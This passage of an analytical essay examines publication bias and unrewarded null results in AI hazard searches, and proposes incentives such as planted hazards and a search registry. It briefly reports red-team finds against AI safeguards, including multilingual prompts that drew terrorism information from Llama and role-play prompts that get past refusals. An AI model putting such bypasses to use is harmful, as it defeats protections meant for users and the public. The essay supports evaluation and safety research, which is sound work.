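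The penalty was no smaller when experts had predicted the null result. When they had predicted a large effect, it grew by a further 6.3 points, although a null result that contradicts the experts should change more minds. Only 3.4 per cent of the economists invited took part, and they were guessing how journals would treat hypothetical papers. But a researcher deciding whether to write up a null result makes the same guess, so expecting a penalty can stop them from writing it up even if editors would have treated the paper fairly.

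Some journals try to remove the penalty for null results with Registered Reports. Reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers have any data, and the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

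The second figure is too high to be the true success rate. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would succeed only 80 per cent of the time. Hidden null results probably explain only part of the difference, though. Suppose the true success rate is 44 per cent and psychologists publish 60 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of null results, as in the TESS sample. The published success rate would then be about 70 per cent. The rest of the difference must have other causes, such as researchers trying several analyses until one works, or choosing Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

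### Twenty searches for a hazard that does not exist

Suppose twenty teams independently search an AI model for a hazard it does not have, and each team has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance that all twenty correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one reports the hazard. If teams publish only when they find something, readers see any false alarms but none of the searches that correctly found nothing.

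Readers should draw different conclusions depending on how much of this they know. For example, a reader might initially give the hazard a 10 per cent probability and know that each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding the hazard if it is real.

| What the reader knows | Probability of the hazard |
|---|---|
| One team searched and found it | 57% |
| Twenty teams searched and at least one found it | 15% |
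| Twenty teams searched, one found it and nineteen did not | Less than one in a million |

The middle row applies if a journal publishes the first find and rejects the rest as repetition. If every find is published and readers know that twenty teams searched, they can infer that the nineteen missing results were null and use the last row. Knowing the number of searches would therefore correct most of the error, even if nobody wrote up a null result.

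The last row assumes independent misses, so it would not hold if the nineteen teams used the same faulty grading software. In an open-ended search, a null result counts against another team's find only if the search covered the area where that team found it, and readers cannot check this when the search is unpublished.

Missing null results also affect later searches, because testers who read only about successful searches will look in the same places and may repeat searches that found nothing. The same could happen to AI systems that do research. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that such systems draw their hypotheses from the published literature and pass the output of each stage to the next, so publication bias in the literature carries through to later stages.

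### When the null result is the welcome one

A university researcher can publish a paper about breaking a well-known model, but probably not one about failing to break it. A developer can publish either result in its own system card, but a hazard may delay its product, while a null result helps to sell it. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic present test results as reasons to think their models are not too dangerous, usually without explaining why the results, which often look strong, indicate safety. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. So developers do publish some unwelcome results, but outsiders can't tell how many they withhold.

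The two groups have opposite preferences, so readers should react differently when each group publishes nothing. Suppose a reader knows that a search took place. As before, the prior probability of a real hazard is 10 per cent, and the searchers detect a real hazard 60 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A university team publishes 60 per cent of its finds and 20 per cent of its null results, the rates in the TESS sample. For the developer, we use invented rates of 30 per cent for finds and 90 per cent for null results.

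| What the reader sees | Probability of a hazard, university team | Probability of a hazard, developer |
|---|---|---|
| A published find | 57% | 57% |
| A published null result | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Nothing | 7.4% | 28% |

The developer publishes nothing 46 per cent of the time when there is a hazard, nearly always because it found the hazard and withheld it, and 13 per cent of the time when there is none. Its failure to publish is therefore evidence of a hazard, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5. A university team that publishes nothing most likely found nothing and lost interest, so its failure to publish is slightly reassuring.

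The first two rows are the same for both groups. When a reader knows that only one search took place, the searcher's preference doesn't weaken a published result as evidence, because it changes the chance of publication by the same factor whether or not the hazard is real. The developer's preference misleads readers when the developer runs several searches and publishes the cleanest result, or when nobody knows that an unpublished search took place.

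Governments can withhold findings too. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an investigation by the magazine WIRED, says the participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The participants also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use.

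NIST never published the report. One participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hints at the reason by noting that it was January 2025, when a new US administration took office. Several people told WIRED that officials had withheld the findings to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. The Department of Commerce and NIST declined to comment, so the motive is less certain than the fact that the report wasn't published.

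The US government does not withhold all such work. NIST's centre for AI testing, CAISI, has since published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about a contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan and others. But before WIRED's article appeared in August 2025, an outsider who noticed that NIST had published nothing about the exercise could easily have assumed there was little to report. The exercise had in fact produced 139 finds, some of which might have warned people using those systems.

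### A null result that reached the public

In February 2026 the research nonprofit Active Site published a null result on whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks the participants attempted a set of tasks with low-risk materials, and assessors judged the results without knowing who was in which group.

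Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The difference was not significant, but the trial had less statistical power than intended because its designers had expected success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

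If the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, "no significant difference" has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 for a doubling and 0.28 for a tripling. A reader who had given either effect a probability of 10 per cent should lower it to about 7 per cent for the doubling and 3 per cent for the tripling. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against large effects than against moderate ones.

Hong and colleagues reported a null main result, but they also reported evidence that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. In a model fitted afterwards to all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the report had given only the main result, readers would not have learned of a probable modest benefit.

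Most readers seem to have taken the result as mild reassurance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect". One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but warns that the trial covered a single threat and that such trials may underestimate what models can do in real use. For instance, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Developers also released new models during the trial, so the result described an older generation by the time it appeared.

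The change in opinions was unusually well recorded. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biology experts and skilled forecasters before the result was known and 65 of them afterwards. The median forecaster had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, the same change one person would make by giving the trial a likelihood ratio of about two thirds.

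A reader who saw only this trial could still have underestimated the risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, tested beginners on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The two results are compatible because laboratory work also takes manual skill, and readers needed both to see where the models helped.

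Several things made the biology trial easier to publish than an open-ended search would have been. The team had one question and could say how large an effect its data made unlikely. It had registered the trial before the participants started, so outsiders could have noticed if no result appeared. An advisory board weighed the dangers of publishing before it approved the paper, which was manageable because the paper had a clear subject. Experts had also made forecasts, so readers could see that the result was surprising. The economists in Chopra's experiment expected journals to be less willing to publish a surprising null result, but the METR author gives the surprise as a main reason this one was informative.

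An open-ended search that finds no hazards doesn't rule out a particular effect size or contradict a forecast. The most useful parts of a paper reporting such a search may be its list of unsearched areas and its dropped leads, and an advisory board would have to consider the dangers of each.

The biology result was also acceptable to its sponsors. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI developers and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or execution. Nothing suggests that the Forum would have blocked a worrying result, but we cannot tell from this trial how easily one would have been published.

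### Remedies, and who uses them

Registering a study before it starts is the oldest remedy, but AI evaluators have barely adopted it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI publication venues do not require it, and researchers in other fields who have tried it recommend it but report more stress and longer projects. In June 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) was still urging conferences and journals to ask authors whether they had registered their studies and, if not, why not. Carro et al. (2026) propose a registration and reporting procedure for AI evaluations. The biology trial shows that registration is practical, but the trial was a controlled experiment with one main question, not an open-ended search.

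When a developer commissions five searches and publishes only one clean result, readers need a register of whole studies to know that the other four exist. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a team runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* also used equivalence testing, which makes a null result easier to publish. The researchers registered a margin of two percentage points before they compared safety scores under different conditions. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out every difference larger than the margin, in either direction. If they do, the researchers can claim that any difference is smaller than two points, rather than only that they failed to find one.

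Supporting a claim of equivalence takes a lot of data. If two versions of a model each give unsafe answers 10 per cent of the time, testers need about 1,200 independent answers from each version, even when the two observed rates match exactly. Equivalence testing also requires a quantity to measure, so it can help with specific hazards that an open-ended search finds, but not with the search itself.

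Registered Reports would suit open-ended searches better, because reviewers can judge how a team plans to search without knowing what it will find. The main obstacle is time. The METR author says that developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, which is too short for a journal to review a plan. A team could instead ask reviewers to approve a general method before a model exists and then apply it to each new release. The journal would have to publish every result, including uninteresting ones.

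With a public registry of searches, readers of the one positive result in the earlier example would have known that twenty teams had searched. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers such a registry and raises two difficulties: researchers should not have to publish dangerous results, but registering a search and then publishing nothing may reveal that they found something. The second difficulty could be serious, since in the table above a reader's estimate rose from 10 to 28 per cent when a developer published nothing. The registry could reduce this problem by holding back every result, null or not, for the same fixed period, so that a missing report would reveal nothing during that time.

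The other difficulty is that a registry works only if most teams join, and each team takes on the burden of registering while the others get the benefit. Sponsors could make registration a condition of payment. Franco and colleagues similarly propose that funders penalise researchers who fail to write up funded work.

Machine learning has had workshops for negative results since 2020, including Insights from Negative Results in NLP and I Can't Believe It's Not Better. They mostly attract papers on methods that failed to work, rather than safety searches that found no problem. The field still needs these workshops. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* cites a 2024 review of machine-learning methods for equations about fluids, in which 79 percent of the claims to have beaten conventional methods relied on weak comparisons. But new venues alone are not enough, because most of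 the unpublished null results in the TESS sample were never written up. Franco and colleagues therefore ask for high-status outlets, which would give researchers a reason to write.

Developers could also share their search logs with one another in confidence. Suppose five developers train their models in similar ways, so that a hazard in one model is likely to be in all of them, and each developer's search has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. A developer that initially puts the probability of the hazard at 10 per cent should lower it to 7.2 per cent if it knows only its own null result. If it could see that all five had found nothing, and their searches were independent, it could lower the probability to 1.8 per cent. Sharing logs would also warn the other developers if one of them found a hazard.

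Such a log could include details that would be unsafe to publish, but it would do little for public trust unless a regulator or outside auditor could read it too. Its contents would also have to be comparable. A network of government AI institutes has begun working on this for evaluation reports, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results.

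## Rewarding people whose search finds nothing

Readers can learn from a published null result only if somebody searched carefully, but sponsors find careful searching hard to reward. Suppose a developer hires an outside tester to look for hazards in a new model, and the tester reports that there are none. The manager who commissioned the search must decide whether to pay the tester a bonus and whether to hire them again, although she saw very little of the work.

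### Diligent and idle testers

As in the earlier examples, there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hazard. If it does, a diligent tester would find it 80 per cent of the time, and an idle one, who tries a few obvious prompts and stops, 10 per cent of the time. Neither raises false alarms. The diligent tester therefore reports nothing 92 per cent of the time, and the idle tester 99 per cent of the time. If the manager initially thought the tester equally likely to be diligent or idle, a null result lowers the probability that the tester was diligent only from 50 to 48 per cent.

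A find would raise the probability that a tester is diligent to 89 per cent, but even diligent testers find something in only 8 per cent of assignments. Ten null results in a row, on ten different models, would lower the probability of diligence only to 32 per cent. Diligent testers have a 43 per cent chance of such a run, so a manager who drops every tester who has one will lose almost half of the diligent ones.

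Rewarding finds also poorly reflects what the developer gains from the search. In the release example with a 10 per cent prior, only a null result changed the developer's decision, so a bonus for finds would pay out only when the search had not affected that decision.

### Why organisations neglect this kind of work

Manufacturers have long had a similar problem with preventive work. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They argue that companies neglect preventive work because its benefits take longer to appear. An extra hour of production raises output the same day, while an hour of maintenance or training may take months to show any benefit. When staff skip maintenance, output rises at first because the machines keep running for a while. Later the machines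 break down more often, and repairs leave staff even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Managers often misread the early rise in output. In one of the paper's examples, a manager wants six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only that output rose by six hours' worth, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. Companies in this position also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects, and those people then promote others like themselves.

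Repenning and Sterman base this on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from telecommunications to oil. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 per cent lower. A team there built a simulation game that let staff see within hours what years of cutting maintenance would do. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that joined the programme, and rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that did not. At a BP refinery in Ohio that used the same game, maintenance costs first rose by 30 per cent, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

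The comparison between plants is weaker evidence than an experiment because better-run plants may have been more likely to join. The refinery's figures come largely from conference presentations about the programme. But both companies could eventually see the benefit of prevention in their breakdown records. A search team whose null results are correct has no such record, because nobody can count the hazards that a model never had. A manager who waits to see the benefits of searching may never see them.

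In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) gives a reason why organisations drift away from open-ended work even when everyone works hard. He distinguishes exploitation (refining what already works) from exploration (trying new possibilities). The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to another part of the organisation, so people get quicker and clearer feedback from exploitation. As they get better at a familiar activity, it becomes more rewarding, and they do more of it.

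A tester who has learned to get past a model's refusals with role-play prompts can expect to find a few more such prompts every week. If she instead spends a week studying how several agents behave together, she may find nothing, and any benefit may go to a different team a year later. Each success with role-play also makes her better at it and makes studying groups of agents look less worthwhile.

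March's evidence is a simulation of an organisation of 50 people with differing beliefs about 30 statements, each either true or false. The organisation also had official beliefs. In each round, people adopted some of the official beliefs, and the official beliefs moved towards the views of those who knew more. The process ended when everyone agreed. Across 80 runs for each setting, organisations generally ended up knowing more when people were slow to adopt the official beliefs, because the organisation could learn only from people who disagreed with it.

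By the same logic, a red team that quickly trains newcomers in its usual methods may lose the variety it needs to find unlisted hazards. But the simulation shows only that this can happen under March's assumptions, not how often it happens in real teams or how much they lose.

### Contracts that tolerate early failure

Sponsors can change these incentives by changing when they give rewards. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who chooses between a familiar method and a new one over two periods. Suppose, with invented figures, that the familiar method succeeds half of the time. The new method either succeeds 80 per cent of the time or never succeeds, and both are equally likely. In a single period, the new method has a 40 per cent chance of success, so the familiar one is better.

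Over two periods the worker can use what she learns. If she tries the new method, keeps it after a success and goes back to the familiar one after a failure, her chance of success in the second period is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

She can expect 0.4 + 0.62 = 1.02 successes in total, compared with 1.00 if she uses the familiar method twice.

Now suppose that learning the new method takes effort that she values at $5. If her employer pays $100 for each success, exploring brings her $102 on average, or $97 after subtracting the effort, which is less than the $100 she would average with the familiar method. So she won't explore, even if each success is worth $1,000 to her employer and the extra 0.02 successes would therefore be worth $20. If the employer pays only for success in the second period, exploring brings her $62 on average, or $57 after subtracting the effort, compared with $50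 for the familiar method. She now explores, because early failure doesn't reduce her pay and what she learns from it helps her later.

Manso proves more generally that the best contract for motivating exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and rewards later success. Under such a contract, a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people towards familiar methods.

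In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas with 379 people in a laboratory. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best strategy was to move to the school district and change most of the recipe. Participants could make small improvements to the old strategy or risk losing money while they searched for a better one.

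| Contract | Ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| Fixed wage in every round | 60% |
| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |

People who earned a share of all their profits mostly adjusted the old strategy. Those on a fixed wage explored a lot but less systematically. Only 55 per cent of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82 per cent of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds.

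The experiment supports Manso's theory for tasks where there is something better to find and later profits show who found it. An open-ended search may have nothing to find, so a sponsor that wants to reward later success needs another way to measure it.

The sponsor could hold back part of the fee and pay it only if nobody discovers a missed hazard within a year. The diligent tester misses a hazard in 2 per cent of assignments and the idle one in 9 per cent. If half of all missed hazards are discovered within the year, diligence lowers the chance of losing the money by only 3.5 percentage points, so the amount held back would have to be about 29 times the cost of diligent work. Few testers could wait a year for that much money, and those who did would have a strong reason to dispute any hazard found later.

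### Bonuses, fees and grants

A bonus for each real hazard has the same weakness. Diligence raises the tester's chance of finding one from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, so the bonus has to be about 14 times the cost of the extra effort before the tester gains by being diligent.

If the sponsor instead plants hazards in half of the assignments and pays for finding those, diligence raises the chance of a bonus from 5 to 40 per cent. A bonus of about 2.9 times the cost of effort is then enough. In general, if a share *q* of assignments contains a hazard that earns a bonus, the bonus must be at least 1/(0.7*q*) times the cost of effort, where 0.7 is the difference between the two testers' detection probabilities.

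| What earns the bonus | Smallest bonus, in multiples of the cost of effort | Average bonus paid per diligent search | Chance that a diligent tester earns no bonus in ten assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards, present in 1% of models | 143 | 1.14 | 92% |
| Real hazards, present in 10% of models | 14.3 | 1.14 | 43% |
| Planted hazards, in a quarter of assignments | 5.7 | 1.14 | 11% |
| Planted hazards, in half of assignments | 2.9 | 1.14 | 0.6% |

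On average the sponsor pays a diligent tester the same bonus under every scheme, but the schemes differ in how much risk the tester bears. In the lemonade experiment, among participants paid a share of all their profits, the more risk-averse were less likely to find the best strategy. A bonus for rare finds may therefore drive away careful testers who need a steady income. That bonus is also harder to set than one for finding planted hazards, because the sponsor knows exactly how many hazards it has planted but must estimate how common real ones are.

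Large bonuses for real finds also tempt testers to exaggerate trivial ones. Suppose a tester reports a harmless oddity as a hazard, and the sponsor's reviewers accept one such report in ten. If the bonus is 14.3 times the cost of effort, the report earns 1.43 times that cost on average, while diligent searching adds only 1.00 times that cost. The tester would therefore earn more by exaggerating trivial finds than by searching, and the reviewers would have less time for serious reports.

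Planted hazards reduce this temptation because the sponsor can compare a report with what it planted. A tester could still list every suspicion in the hope that one matches, so the sponsor should limit the number of reports or deduct money for false alarms. It should also pay the same bonus for real hazards, so that testers have no reason to work out which hazards are planted and ignore the others. If both kinds earn the bonus, a bonus of 2.4 times the cost of effort would be enough.

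The sponsor must also pay to make the models with planted hazards. Testers who know that half of their assignments contain a planted hazard may stop searching once they find one. To prevent this, the sponsor can plant several hazards in some models and none in others.

A fixed fee protects testers from going unpaid when they find nothing, but it gives them no direct reason to work hard. A sponsor can give them one by auditing their logs and withholding the fee from those who idled. If it audits one log in four and each audit has an 80 per cent chance of catching an idle tester, idling carries a 20 per cent chance of losing the fee. The fee must therefore be at least five times the cost of diligent work to deter idling. An audit can confirm that a tester spent the hours, but the tester may have spent them on 2,000 variations of one prompt. Reviewers should also look at how many separate campaigns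 the tester ran and how many new kinds of behaviour were still appearing at the end.

Grants can pay researchers before they start work. Google's vulnerability research grants do this for security researchers, who keep the money whether or not they find a flaw. This suits areas where researchers are unlikely to find anything but a careful search would still be useful. Because the sponsor can't withhold payment afterwards, it must rely on researchers wanting another grant and judge each new application partly by the logs from the researcher's previous grant.

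Participants who were paid a fixed wage in the lemonade experiment were willing to explore but often kept poor records, and testers paid by fee or grant could have the same problem. A sponsor could respond by paying a fee or grant that covers the work, requiring a usable log, and adding a modest bonus for finding planted hazards. The fee or grant keeps careful testers in the job, and the bonus gives them a reason to concentrate.

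### How outside raters credit the search

Developers also respond to what outsiders reward. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, has checked whether companies promise to look for unknown risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published policies for managing severe risks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For full marks on unknown risks, a company had to commit to a dedicated search before release by both its own staff and third parties. Another criterion covered looking for new risks after release.

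| Company | Search for unknown risks before release | Search for new risks after release | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 50% | 21% |
| Cohere | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 34% |
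| Magic | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |

On this scale, 10 per cent means that a framework barely mentions the subject. Amazon and G42 got their few points for indicating that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA for saying that it may test for "emerging risks".

An earlier score sheet for five developers, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, shows in more detail what was missing. It has separate marks for the search method (including time, resources and access to the model) and for the searchers' expertise. All five developers scored zero for the method of their internal search. OpenAI scored 10 per cent for its internal searchers' expertise and 10 per cent for the resources and access it gave third parties, so its overall score for unknown risks was 3 per cent. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero throughout.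 The later assessment, in which OpenAI scored zero, used different criteria, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI had cut back.

These scores measure what companies promise in one document. Stelling and colleagues did not count model cards or research papers, so Anthropic got no credit for the open-ended red teaming it described in 2022. They say that work may have been a discontinued experiment. Anthropic could also score zero even though its system cards describe partly open-ended audits. Companies can also do less than they promise. xAI had committed to publishing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

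The researchers also scored whether a commitment existed, not whether the process would work, and they acknowledge that the scoring took judgement. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which could have affected G42's score. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score. The near-zero scores are therefore good evidence that companies had made almost no public commitment to search for unknown risks, but weak evidence about how much they search.

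A company gains little from making such a commitment and could be fined for breaking it. The criterion for unknown risks before release makes up 5 per cent of the total score, so full marks would raise a company from the median of 18 per cent to 23 per cent. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which could include skipping an open-ended search it had promised.

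Frameworks have also changed in ways that the ratings only partly capture. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. In August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored in February 2026, so its scores in the table describe the older version. In the new version, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, and it published its reasons at length.

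Raters could give companies more credit for searches they have carried out. For example, they could award marks for hours spent searching outside the listed risk categories, a measured detection rate and a list of unsearched areas. A company that found nothing could then score well, but only if it had described its search well enough for others to judge it.

### Pressure to find something, and pressure to find nothing

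A team that reports null results for several years will have to defend its budget. March notes that theorists of organisations commonly assume people search less while results stay above their target. A run of null results looks like good performance, so managers may see less need for the team that produced it. At Du Pont, a member of the team that built the simulation predicted that managers would take people away as soon as the problems declined. Company-wide cost cutting later weakened the programme.

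Null results sometimes justify a smaller budget. Suppose the manager knows that her team is diligent but not whether hazards occur in 10 per cent of models or only 1 per cent, and considers both equally likely. Her initial estimate of 5.5 per cent falls to 3.9 per cent after ten null results from this team. With the losses from the release example, the next search would be worth about 2.9 units, down from 3.7, so she should keep paying for searches unless one costs more than that. If the team had been idle, the same ten null results would have lowered her estimate only to 5.3 per cent. She therefore needs to know how good the team is before deciding whether its record is a reason to cut its budget.

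A team that fears for its budget may start to report weaker findings. Suppose this raises its false alarm rate from 5 to 30 per cent while its detection probability stays at 80 per cent. With a 10 per cent prior, the chance that a reported hazard is real drops from 64 to 23 per cent. The developer will then investigate many harmless oddities and may begin to ignore the team's warnings.

Just before a release, by contrast, testers have a reason to classify a worrying lead as harmless or leave it for the next version. Engineers at one company that Repenning and Sterman studied had a similar reason to hide problems. They called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them overstated progress and hid known defects, hoping that someone else's defects would be discovered first and give them time to catch up.

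This can make a null result useless for the decision it is supposed to inform. Suppose the testers would find 80 per cent of hazards, but colleagues talk them out of reporting 40 per cent of the ones they find. The chance that a hazard reaches the report is then 48 per cent, and a null result lowers a prior of 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent. The developer in the release example has a limit of 5 per cent, so it should still take the precaution. But if it does not know that some hazards went unreported, it will calculate a risk of 2.2 per cent and release the model.

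Few companies have promised safeguards against such pressure. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise not to interfere with evaluators' findings. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail. Some companies may have safeguards that they haven't published.

A developer can reduce both pressures by setting the team's budget for several years in advance and having the team report to somebody who is not responsible for the launch date. Testers' pay should not depend on whether the model ships on time. Manso's model supports the long commitment, and the lemonade experiment suggests that people search less successfully without job security. When Ederer and Manso told participants that poor profits in the first ten rounds would end the experiment early, only 45 per cent found the best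 location, compared with 80 per cent under the same contract without that threat. Promising a payment to those dismissed raised the figure to 65 per cent.

Secure funding could also protect an idle team, so the developer still needs grounds for ending a contract. If it drops testers who report nothing on five ordinary assignments in a row, it will remove 66 per cent of diligent testers and 95 per cent of idle ones. If it instead gives each tester five models with planted hazards and drops anyone who finds fewer than three, it will remove 6 per cent of diligent testers and 99 per cent of idle ones.
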